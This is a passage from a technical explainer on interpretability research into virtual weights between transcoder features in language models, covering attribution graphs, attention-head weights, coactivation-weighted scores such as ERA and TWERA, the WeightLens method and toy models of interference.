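The virtual weight is $0 + 3 + 2 = 5$. A source activation of 2 therefore raises the target's pre-activation by 10. A target with the same encoder vector at layer 3 would have a virtual weight of 0, because only the vector written at layer 2 would reach it.

The extra decoders can greatly change how a connection looks. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues saw this in their 18-layer model too. Information that stays at its original strength then makes up a shrinking share of the stream, so later layers have to write it again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced this path to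 features at layer 1 with decoders for the later layers.

This is easier to read but hides some of the computation. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model works this way, the CLT misrepresents it. A large virtual weight that directly connects two CLT features may therefore correspond to a sequence of steps in the original model.

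### Three routes on one prompt

On a given prompt, a source feature can affect a target feature in three ways, and the virtual weight covers only the first. Residual-direct influence stays at one token position. The source writes to the residual stream, the target reads from it in a later layer, and the contribution is $a_s V_{st}$. Attention-direct influence passes through the OV circuits of one or more attention heads, but through no other feature. Indirect influence passes through other features, as when the source activates a third feature that then affects the target. If the source and the target are at different positions, the source can affect the target only through attention.

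An attribution graph shows all three. Ameisen and colleagues build one for each prompt they study. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the most relevant output logits, and error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An edge from $s$ to $t$ has the strength

$$a_s\, w_{s \to t} ,$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the residual-direct and attention-direct routes. Indirect influence appears as a chain of edges.

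Ameisen and colleagues get a single number for each edge by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. This makes everything between two features linear, and the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. With the error nodes included, the graph exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on that prompt.

The replacement model need not respond to changes as the original model does. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Testing a single direct edge is not very informative, because the experiment repeats the arithmetic used to compute the edge. With attention patterns frozen, suppressing the source must change the target by nearly the predicted amount. Indirect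 effects are a better test. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the changes in later features with the influence the graph predicted over all paths. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72.

Freezing the patterns also leaves out any influence on where the model attends. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the right letters in the right places, but "National" has hardly any effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

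In an attribution graph, a source that is inactive on the prompt has $a_s = 0$, so its edges vanish however large its virtual weights are. Olah and colleagues later described avoiding interference weights as the main reason for studying these graphs. The graphs are still large. Around a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

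### Weights that pass through attention

We can also calculate a fixed number for a route through an attention head, by placing the head's OV matrix between the decoder and the encoder. If the source is at position $j$ and the target at position $i$, the contribution through one head is

$$a_s\, A_{ij}\, \left( \mathbf{e}_t^{T}\, W_O W_V\, \mathbf{d}_s \right) .$$

The part in brackets never changes, but $A_{ij}$, the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, is different on every prompt.

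Two features with no direct connection can still have a strong one through an attention head, which a list of residual-direct weights would not show. The earlier source at layer 2 and target at layer 3, for example, have a residual-direct weight of 0. Suppose a head in layer 3 has an OV matrix that turns any vector $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ into $(x_3, x_1, 0)$. It turns the source's decoder vector $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(1, 1, 0)$, whose inner product with the target's encoder vector $(1, 2, -1)$ is 3. With a source activation of 2, the head adds 3 to the target's input if half of its attention goes to the source's position, and 0.3 if only a twentieth does.

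Dunefsky and colleagues treat $(W_O W_V)^{T} \mathbf{e}_t$ as a new encoder vector, the direction that the target reads through that head. This vector has its own de-embedding and its own virtual weights with earlier features. Ge and colleagues used weights through heads to explain a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. They tested it on strings like "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". A feature for the opening bracket raised the in-bracket feature, and on average 83.8% of that contribution came through a single head in the next layer. A feature for the closing bracket lowered the in-bracket feature through the same head. This head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, so the fixed part of the weight explains much of what the head does.

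When features are several layers apart, attention can carry the influence through many different chains of heads. In each layer, a path can go through one of $H$ heads or skip them and stay in the residual stream. Over $L$ layers that makes

$$(H + 1)^L$$

paths. With 16 heads in each of 10 layers there are $17^{10}$, or about 2 trillion. One of these is the residual-direct path, and each of the others has its own product of OV matrices and therefore its own fixed number for every pair of features. This count ignores the token positions through which a chain can pass, which multiply the possibilities further.

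On a single prompt, the total over all paths can be computed without listing them. With the attention patterns frozen, each layer is one linear map, the identity plus the contributions of its heads. Multiplying ten such maps gives the total, and an ordinary backward pass does this efficiently. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, notes that the edges in a CLT attribution graph are totals of this kind. They show how strongly the source affected the target, but not through which heads. The total doesn't provide a description that holds on every prompt, because each path's contribution changes with the attention patterns along it.

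In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) shortened the paths by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers. An edge can then pass through several heads in parallel but never in sequence. For each head they calculated a "head loading", the head's contribution to the edge, which combines the activations of both features, the fixed number for the head's OV circuit, and the attention between the two positions.

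This required them to give up transcoders, so edges that go through an MLP again depend on the neurons in between and have no fixed weight. Kamath and colleagues had also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but the reconstruction errors built up across layers and error nodes dominated the graphs.

Even the weight through a single head may be the wrong quantity to calculate. Jermyn and colleagues trained an attention version of a transcoder, in which each feature moves between positions using its own mixture of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. If these results, which they presented as preliminary, hold up, a useful connection is often spread over several heads, and the weight through any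 one head measures only part of it.

### Attention scores and pairs of features

The weights through OV circuits describe what a head moves once its pattern is fixed. To explain the pattern, we have to go back to the score $s_{ij} = x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K x_j$, in which the residual stream occurs twice. If we write the streams at both positions as sums of features, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{p,\, q} a_p\, a_q \left( \mathbf{d}_p^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, \mathbf{d}_q \right) + \text{terms for biases and errors} .$$

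Here $p$ runs over the features at the query position $i$, which receives information, and $q$ runs over those at the key position $j$, which supplies it. The number in brackets is again a fixed weight, but it applies to a pair of features. If the weight is 0.5 and the features have activations 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. A query feature's effect on attention therefore depends on the activations of the key features, so a list of weights for single features can't replace the list for pairs. With a hundred active features at each position, a single attention score in one head has 10,000 terms.

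Ge and colleagues worked through such a case in GPT-2 Small, using the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", one feature promoted the "M" that comes next. Most of its input came through one induction head from features on the first "M". The feature pairs that contributed most to the head's attention had a "Web" feature at the query and a feature for tokens that follow "Web" at the key. This is the induction mechanism described in 2021, but in terms of features rather than whole heads.

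Kamath and colleagues applied the decomposition to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The earlier attribution graph had shown only a direct edge from "Sally" to the answer, which didn't explain why the model attended to that name. The pair weights showed that the heads attended to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. To check this, Kamath and colleagues took a group of heads with high loadings on this edge, which made up between 3 and 10% of all heads, and reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

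A longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", shows why a single score for each feature cannot replace the pairs. After the second "Aunt Mary", query features for "Mary" interacted with key features for tokens that follow "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. But the "Mary" query features interacted little with the aunt-or-uncle key features. If each feature had its own strength, and a pair's weight were the product of the two strengths, that interaction would also have been large.

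Kamath and colleagues were also surprised by how the model checks the colour of a banana. It answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. The pair of yellow and banana features raised the attention scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, and the pair of red and banana features did the reverse. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". They found no clear sign that the model first works out a banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

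Most of this evidence comes from single prompts, and Kamath and colleagues warn that they named heads after what those heads do on the prompt studied. For the matching heads, they also looked at the weights alone. Across features in general, the pair weights tended to be positive in heads that respond to a match and negative in heads that respond to a mismatch. The eigenvalues of $W_Q^{T} W_K$, which do not depend on the choice of features, showed the same tendency, and this is the closest they came to determining a head's function without a prompt.

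A positive pair weight raises an attention score, but as with logits, only the differences between scores matter after the softmax. So a key feature that is active everywhere may have large weights and no influence on the attention pattern. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key matrices according to token position. In those models, a pair of features has a different weight in a head for each distance between tokens.

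### What the size and the sign mean

Without normalisation, the virtual weight between two features is exactly the amount by which the target's pre-activation changes, along the direct path, for each unit of the source's activation. Activations are never negative, so a positive weight always raises the pre-activation of the target when the source is active, and a negative weight always lowers it. If the target is a logit, there is no threshold to overcome. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the logit for "basketball" and negative ones to the logit for "football".

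Whether a target feature becomes active depends on more than one weight. The source in the first example adds 10 to its target. If the target has a bias of $-4$ and a JumpReLU threshold of 3, then with no other input its pre-activation is 6, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 6. If another active feature contributes $-4$, the pre-activation falls to 2 and the target is off. A further contribution of $-4$ has no effect because the target is already off. The effect of the same negative weight can therefore vary between texts, depending on which other features are active.

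A feature can also contribute more than 100% of another feature's activation. In the bracket strings, the opening-bracket feature supplied 104.1% of the in-bracket feature's activation at "1" and 314.2% at "3", which comes after an inner bracket has closed. Negative contributions, mostly from the closing bracket, cancelled the excess. Anyone looking only at the positive weights would have overestimated the activation at "3" by a factor of about three.

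*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a feature in a one-layer model whose direct weights are misleading on their own. The feature is strongly active on some line breaks in code and weakly active on a few other whitespace tokens. But the line-break token has only a small positive weight to it, and the other whitespace tokens have its strongest negative weights. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position information arriving through attention almost exactly cancels them.

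Attention to earlier tokens such as "public" and ");" supplies the signal that activates this feature. The signal is similarly strong at line breaks and other whitespace, but the other whitespace tokens have negative direct weights, so it takes a stronger signal to activate the feature there. The direct weights thus determine which token the feature responds to most readily, even though they contribute almost nothing to its activation.

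Because contributions add up before the nonlinearity, there are also patterns that no set of weights can produce in one step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that should be active whenever two digits add up to 5. Let $h(m, n)$ be its pre-activation for the digits $m$ and $n$. If each digit makes its own contribution, then

$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4) .$$

The feature should be active in both cases on the left. At least one of the cases on the right must then reach the same threshold, even though those sums are 4 and 6. The model needs intermediate features that respond to particular combinations of digits, and Ameisen and colleagues found such features in both models they studied. The weight from a single digit to the sum feature therefore omits an essential part of the computation.

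### Why the scale is partly arbitrary

Two transcoders can compute exactly the same function and have different virtual weights. Take any feature and multiply its encoder vector, bias and threshold by a positive number $c$. Its activation is now $c$ times as large on every input, and it switches on in the same places as before. Then divide its decoder vectors by $c$. What the feature writes to the stream has not changed, since

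$$(c\, a_s) \left( \frac{1}{c}\, \mathbf{d}_s \right) = a_s\, \mathbf{d}_s .$$

But all virtual weights from this feature are now $c$ times smaller, and those into it are $c$ times larger. For $c = 2$, the source in the first example has activation 4 instead of 2 and a weight of 2.5 instead of 5, so it still adds 10 to the target.

The reconstruction error is the same for any $c$. So is the sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used for their CLT, because it depends on each activation multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vectors, and this product does not change with $c$. The scale of a feature therefore depends on details of training, such as how it started.

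Because features can be rescaled, only some comparisons between weights make sense. If a target has weights of 5 and 3 from two sources, rescaling one source could reverse their order. Rescaling one target could likewise reverse the order of a source's weights to two target features. A feature's weights to the logits are safer to compare with each other, because the logits have a fixed scale and rescaling the feature multiplies all these weights by the same factor. Token-to-logit weights can't be rescaled at all, because a token is either present or not.

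One could set each feature's scale by convention, for example by giving all decoder vectors length 1 or giving every feature the same average activation, but each convention would rank the weights differently. Attribution graphs multiply the weight by the source's actual activation on one prompt, which removes the source's arbitrary scale factor but not the target's.

### Normalisation

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $\sigma$ that measures how large the vector is at that position. Many transformers also subtract the mean and multiply by learned constants, but these steps are the same for every input, so we can fold them into the encoder vector. The residual-direct contribution then becomes

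$$\frac{a_s\, V_{st}}{\sigma} .$$

$V_{st}$ is still fixed, but its effect on the target depends on $\sigma$. The source that added 10 when $\sigma = 1$ adds only 2.5 when $\sigma = 4$. The target's bias and threshold do not shrink with the contribution, so the same source activation may switch the target on in one text but not in another. At a single position, however, all direct contributions to a target share the same $\sigma$, so it does not change their signs or order.

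Dunefsky and colleagues treat the division by $\sigma$ as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate by comparing the length of the vector before and after normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues freeze $\sigma$ at its value on the prompt. Both approaches ignore that features can affect $\sigma$. A feature's output is part of the vector that determines $\sigma$, so a feature with a large output can weaken every other contribution to a target, even if its own virtual weight to that target is zero. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why their frozen graphs were much worse at predicting the size of a perturbation's effects than their direction.

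Turner and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving normalisation out of their one-layer model. Each path outside the softmax and the transcoder's JumpReLU is then a fixed product of matrices, so on every input a virtual weight of 5 adds 5 to its target per unit of the source's activation.

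## March 2025: large connections that are never used, and weighting by coactivation

When Ameisen and colleagues presented their cross-layer transcoders in March 2025, they also tried to interpret virtual weights without a prompt. They took a feature from their 18-layer research model, labelled "Say a game name" because it promotes the names of games, and listed its largest positive and negative virtual weights. The connected features included another that promotes game names and one for ultimate frisbee, but many of the others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

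Ameisen and colleagues attributed lists like this to interference. Poor transcoder features could also produce such a list, in which case no way of sorting the weights would help. Their transcoders for this model have up to 10 million features, which all share one residual stream, so nearly every feature has some virtual weight to every feature in a later layer, including features that never occur in the same text. If interference is the problem, some of the largest weights should connect features that are never active together.

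### Counting unused weights

The direct path between two features stays at one token position, so a virtual weight has no effect on a token where its source is inactive. If the source is active but the target is off, removing a positive weight would only lower the target's pre-activation, and the target would stay off. A positive weight can therefore change the target's activation only on tokens where both features are active. Ameisen and colleagues called a weight unused if its two features never coactivated in their data.

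They sampled 1,000 features, spread equally over the layers, from those that were active on a set of addition problems and had survived pruning in the attribution graphs. They computed all the virtual weights into and out of these features, and recorded coactivations over about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data.

Most of the weights were small, and most of the small ones were unused. In many bins of the histogram, fewer than one weight in ten connected a pair of features that had ever coactivated. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile were also unused. Only one weight in a million lies above that percentile, but in a transcoder with 10 million features, 1,000 features have up to 10 billion connections, so around ten thousand weights would still be above it.

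Ameisen and colleagues called this suggestive of interference but not conclusive, because 150 million tokens may not include the texts in which a connection matters. A rough calculation supports their caution. In their largest transcoder for this model, 88 features were active per token on average, so an average feature was active on about nine tokens in a million. Two such features, if independent, would both be active on about one token in 13 billion. We would therefore expect to find no coactivation of an ordinary pair in 150 million tokens just by chance.

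The very large positive weights are better evidence, since a strong positive connection should tend to make the two features active together. But a useful connection between two rare features could easily have gone unobserved. The sample also came from features involved in arithmetic, and these features may not be typical.

The count also can't show which of the used weights are helpful. A weight between two features that often coactivate might still push the model towards wrong predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that the unused weights had been called interference without further evidence. The paper attributes the count to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the count was done on the 18-layer model.

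### Expected residual attribution

If the trouble with virtual weights is that many of them are never used, one remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how much the data uses it. Ameisen and colleagues did this in two ways. The simpler one is the expected residual attribution, or ERA. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ it is

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\; V_{st} .$$

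$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in the data. The factor $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere, so the source's activation counts only where the target is also active. On each of those tokens, the source contributes $a_s V_{st}$ to the target along the direct path. ERA is the average of these contributions, with zeros for all other tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues had already used this kind of average with their transcoders. ERA is similar to drawing an attribution graph for every token and averaging the edges between features at the same position, except that it leaves out everything that passes through attention.

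The second version is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st} .$$

TWERA changes the weighting because weak activations are often polysemantic. A feature for games might activate strongly on names of games and weakly on unrelated words, and ERA treats both cases alike. The fraction in TWERA is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation.

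For example, take ten tokens and a target that has activation 4 on the first, 1 on the second, and 0 on the others. Three sources connect to it:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation on token 1 | On token 2 | On token 3 | On the other seven | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.6 | 3 |

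A has by far the largest virtual weight of any source, but both of its scores are zero because it is active only on token 3, where the target is off. On that token, A adds 6 to the target's pre-activation, which the target's bias and other inputs outweigh.

B's weight is one twelfth the size, but B is active whenever the target is. For ERA, the average that multiplies the weight is $(6 + 1)/10 = 0.7$, so the result is $0.7 \cdot 0.5 = 0.35$. For TWERA, the numerator is $(4 \cdot 6 + 1 \cdot 1)/10 = 2.5$ and the denominator is $(4 + 1)/10 = 0.5$. Their ratio is 5, so the result is $5 \cdot 0.5 = 2.5$.

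The two scores also differ in how they treat rare targets. If we add ten more tokens on which the target is off, B's TWERA remains 2.5, but its ERA halves because the same contributions are now spread over twice as much text. A connection that matters a lot to a rare feature can therefore have a tiny ERA and a large TWERA.

Both scores partly solve the problem of arbitrary scale. If we double a source's activations and halve its decoder vectors, neither score changes. If we double a target's encoder vector, bias and threshold, both scores double. So we can use the scores to compare the sources of one target, but a comparison between targets of one source still depends on how training happened to scale each target.

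When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the "Say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of the top entries made sense. The second game-name feature and the ultimate frisbee feature stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out. The researchers concluded that interference had obscured useful information in the virtual weights.

### What coactivation gets wrong

That conclusion may overstate the role of the weights. Features related to games occur together in texts about games, so a list sorted by coactivation alone would probably look sensible too. Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of this in their results. Many connections with extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values, so coactivation had reordered the connections far more than was needed to remove a few large unused weights.

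Source C in the example has this problem. It has the smallest weight of the three but the highest TWERA, because it is strongly active on every token. The score correctly measures C's contribution, which is 3 on every token. But a constant contribution works like a bias, so C doesn't help explain when the target is active. A small weight doesn't guarantee a low TWERA unless the weight is exactly zero.

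The scores also depend on the text. If token 1 were missing from the data, B's TWERA would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 with the same model and transcoder. Data with little text about games could give unreliable scores for features about games.

Inhibition is a more serious problem, because more data would not solve it. Suppose other inputs bring a target's pre-activation to 5, and a source with activation 1 has a weight of $-2$ to the target. The pre-activation falls to 3, both features are active, and the connection receives a negative score. If the weight is $-8$ instead, the pre-activation falls to $-3$ and the target switches off. If this happens whenever the source is active, the two features never coactivate, so ERA and TWERA are both zero even though the inhibition is stronger.

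For the same reason, Ameisen and colleagues drew no conclusion from the many large negative weights they counted as unused. Some may be interference, but others may appear unused because they keep the target feature from activating.

Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question depends partly on this kind of silencing. In their companion study, Ameisen's group found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about someone familiar to the model, such as Michael Jordan. To explain why a model makes up an answer about someone unfamiliar, we need to find what switched the "can't answer" features off, and scores based on coactivation would miss a connection that always switches them off. The group found the relevant features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about a made-up "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active on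 at least one prompt from each pair.

Recomputing the target's activation without the weight avoids the problem. Turner and colleagues did this in 2026 when they scored the weights of their small model.

### Two-digit addition

Ameisen and colleagues' other remedy was to leave the virtual weights unchanged and look at far fewer features. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 problems of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers between 0 and 99, and kept only the features active on at least 10 of them. For the 18-layer model, they published a map of the weights among 2,931 features that are prominent on such problems. These features form at most about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion in a transcoder of 10 million features.

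The features are also unusually easy to understand in this setting. We can plot a feature's activation at the "=" sign on a 100 by 100 grid, with one point per problem. A feature that responds to one of the two numbers gives a horizontal or vertical stripe, one that responds to a particular sum gives a diagonal, and one that responds to the last digits of both numbers gives regularly spaced dots. The plot describes the feature completely for these 10,000 problems, so we don't have to guess its meaning from samples of text.

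Ameisen and colleagues found that most connections made sense once they knew what the two features responded to. Features for a single number fed "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. These fed features for sums that end in 5, which also received input from the lookup features for 7 and 8. Less precise features represented the approximate size of the sum. Later features combined the last digit with the approximate size to identify a particular sum, such as 95. The lookup features also connected directly to the output, where they promoted numbers with the right last digit. Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last few layers.

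Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku supported the separation between last digit and size. Given 36 + 59, the model answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for the sum's last digit weakened, while those for its size stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 plus 9, but that may be a coincidence, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

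Addition is the clearest case in Ameisen and colleagues' work of virtual weights that explain a computation on thousands of inputs at once. This depends on addition being narrow enough to test completely and familiar enough that people know in advance which connections would be sensible. Even here, they mislabelled features when they relied on ordinary text alone. They mistook a lookup feature for 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the text that tended to follow it.

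The map also covers only what these features do when the model adds numbers. If one of them is active in other texts, the map leaves out its connections to features outside the 2,931, which may matter more there. In the companion study, Ameisen and colleagues had one success beyond arithmetic, where a feature for harmful requests in general received its input from features for specific kinds of harm. But they mostly found the connections between features hard to understand without a prompt.

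### Descriptions from the weights alone

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, were more optimistic about reading the weights directly. Their method, WeightLens, describes a feature by the tokens that activate it, without needing a large dataset or a language model to write the description. They tried it on per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

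WeightLens treats a virtual weight as meaningful only if it is an outlier. To find candidate tokens for a feature, Golimblevskaia and colleagues computed its weights from all tokens in the vocabulary and kept those at least 4 standard deviations above the average, or 4.5 for the two newer models. They then applied a threshold of 3 standard deviations to its weights from features in earlier layers. The feature inherits the tokens that describe the earlier features above this threshold, so they worked through the model from the first layer to the last. Finally, they ran the model on each candidate token by itself and discarded any that did not activate the feature.

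The last step is essential because a lot of interference still passes the thresholds. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If the weights into a feature followed a normal distribution, about 22 weights from each earlier layer would be more than 3 standard deviations above the average by chance.

A feature in layer 20 of Gemma that is active on forms of the word "all" shows how the weights can both mislead and help. The tokens with the largest weights to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But it also had a very large weight from a feature in layer 18, whose own largest weights were from "All", "all" and "ALL". When Golimblevskaia and colleagues made an attribution graph for "The team completed all", the layer-18 feature was the second-largest contributor (8.03), after the embedding of "all" itself (8.91). Yet "all" had not been among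 the layer-20 feature's top tokens by weight.

WeightLens found at least one confirmed token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In a comparison on about 250 features per layer, judged by a language model, its descriptions were about as clear as, or clearer than, descriptions written from the texts that activate each feature most. They also did at least as well at identifying text that activates the feature. But they more often missed other situations in which the feature is active, presumably because many features depend on context as well as the current token.

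One such feature, in layer 3 of Gemma, is active in Python code that draws plots. It has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words like "plots" and "plotted", which seems plausible. But these words don't activate it outside such code, so WeightLens discarded them. WeightLens confirmed "receptor", which activates the feature but is unrelated to plotting. In Gemma and Llama, features with confirmed tokens were rarest in the middle layers, where many features respond only to very specific contexts.

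These results show that large virtual weights can lead to a correct description of many features, but they provide less evidence about the individual weights. A token that passes the test activates the feature, but it may do so through a different path from the one that suggested the token. The test also cannot confirm a connection that works only in context, and the method produced no description for a majority of features in Gemma and Llama.

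Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA often differs greatly from the weights themselves and depends on the dataset used for the coactivation statistics, so it is not fully weight-based. The difference from the weights is a real weakness, which Ameisen and colleagues had raised themselves. The dependence on data is harder to avoid, because the encoder and decoder vectors don't show whether two features ever occur together in text. WeightLens also has to run the model to discard misleading connections, though on single tokens instead of millions of words of ordinary text.

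### Why researchers turned to single prompts

Attribution graphs avoid most of this difficulty, which was the main reason Olah and colleagues gave for studying them. With around a hundred features active on a token, the graph has about 5,000 feature pairs at that position instead of trillions, and it excludes unused weights.

Some interference remains in the graph. If two active features have an accidental weight between them, that weight appears as an edge like any other. This is correct for explaining a single output, since the accidental weight did affect the target on that prompt. But we can't determine from the edge alone whether the connection usually helps the model, or whether it has any effect in other texts.

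Ameisen and colleagues say the ultimate aim is a circuit whose units and connections are interpretable and hold for every input. Their graphs fall short of this, they say, because each is valid only for its own prompt. The graphs also show only active features by default, so to explain why a "can't answer" feature stayed off, a researcher has to suspect that it matters and add it by hand.

Recovering a general mechanism by comparing graphs from many prompts is also hard. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a general feature for saying "during" would be, but found none. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features from larger transcoders tended to be even more specific. Even if the model used much the same mechanism on all twelve prompts, the graphs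 would show it with different features and edges.

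## July 2025: toy models in which the right weights are known

A strict test of a method for sorting virtual weights needs a network whose correct connections we know in advance. Sensible-looking results aren't enough, since sorting by coactivation alone may produce them too. Olah and colleagues used two such networks in an informal note published on 29 July 2025. They ask readers to treat its results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes briefly at a lab meeting, and to place little confidence in any of its claims.

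### Copying features through a bottleneck

Olah and colleagues started with the small network that Elhage and colleagues had used in their 2022 work on superposition to study how a network arranges feature directions. The network compresses its input into fewer dimensions and then reproduces it. Olah and colleagues treated it as an identity circuit, which should connect each feature to its own copy with strength 1 and to nothing else. The ideal weights therefore form the identity matrix, and we can check every entry of the observed virtual weights $U = W^{T}W$ against it, as with the pentagon.

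### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues offer two main definitions. The first compares each virtual weight with the ideal one. If $A$ is the matrix of ideal weights, then

$$U_{ij} = A_{ij} + (U_{ij} - A_{ij}) ,$$

and the part in brackets is interference. A weight of 0.7 whose ideal value is 1 thus has an interference part of $-0.3$.

The second definition ignores the ideal matrix and measures what happens to the loss $L$ when we set a single virtual weight to zero:

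$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(U) .$$

A weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. This definition classifies each weight as a whole instead of splitting it into two parts, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later adopted it.

The two can disagree. Suppose an output should copy feature 1, which is active on half of all inputs. The output also has a weight of 0.5 from feature 2 and one of $-0.5$ from feature 3. Features 2 and 3 always occur together, on a tenth of inputs and independently of feature 1. Every active feature has strength 1, and there is no bias. The middle columns give the output on inputs that contain features 2 and 3:

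| Weights removed | Output if feature 1 is active | Output if feature 1 is inactive | Mean squared error over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| from feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| from feature 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| from both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both extra weights are pure interference under the first definition because their ideal value is zero, but they are real under the second because removing either one alone raises the error. Removing both together does not change the error, since they only cancel each other.

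The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the ideal weight is 0.5 and the observed weight is 1.5, an input of 1 gives an error of 1 with the weight and 0.5 without it. The weight is then harmful under the second definition, even though the circuit should have a connection there.

Trained networks do contain weights that compensate for other weights. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues examined a small network that computes the absolute value of each feature. They found a pattern in which one neuron reads one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, and writes to their outputs with the reciprocal strengths, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 2. When the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. Another neuron then strongly inhibits the second output, and the final ReLU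 sets any negative result to zero. An ideal absolute-value circuit would not include this inhibition, but removing it alone would leave the false 4 in the output.

In a language model, nobody knows the ideal weights. Making every virtual weight freely adjustable and continuing to train should remove interference, but Olah and colleagues list several reasons why this would not work cleanly. Features are rarely perfectly monosemantic, so some interference may slightly improve the loss. If several matrices can change at once, training may alter the features and introduce new superposition. Without the bottleneck, the network may also learn connections it never had. They instead suggest learning which existing weights to keep, with a small penalty for each one kept.

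### A hundred features in twenty dimensions

In the first experiment, the network had to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, so on average two were active at once. The task needs only 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights, so the other 9,900 should be zero. If the network kept all its features at full strength, the unwanted weights would have a root mean square of at least 0.20, by the rank argument from 2021 to 2023.

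Olah and colleagues plotted a histogram of the weights and coloured it by $\Delta L$, each weight's effect on the loss. It resembled the two-humped histogram for the Hebrew feature in Bricken and colleagues' language model, though that one did not show the weights' effects on the loss.

They then trained a second network with a different random seed and plotted the two sets of weights against each other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other, so their points formed a cloud like the one Batson had found in 2023.

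A bottleneck is therefore enough to produce both patterns, but in the language model they may instead arise because training left irrelevant weights uncorrected. Olah and colleagues also stopped training the toy networks early because this made them resemble the language model more closely. When they trained the networks fully, the real weights agreed perfectly between seeds and the interference weights still disagreed, but the interference was more structured.

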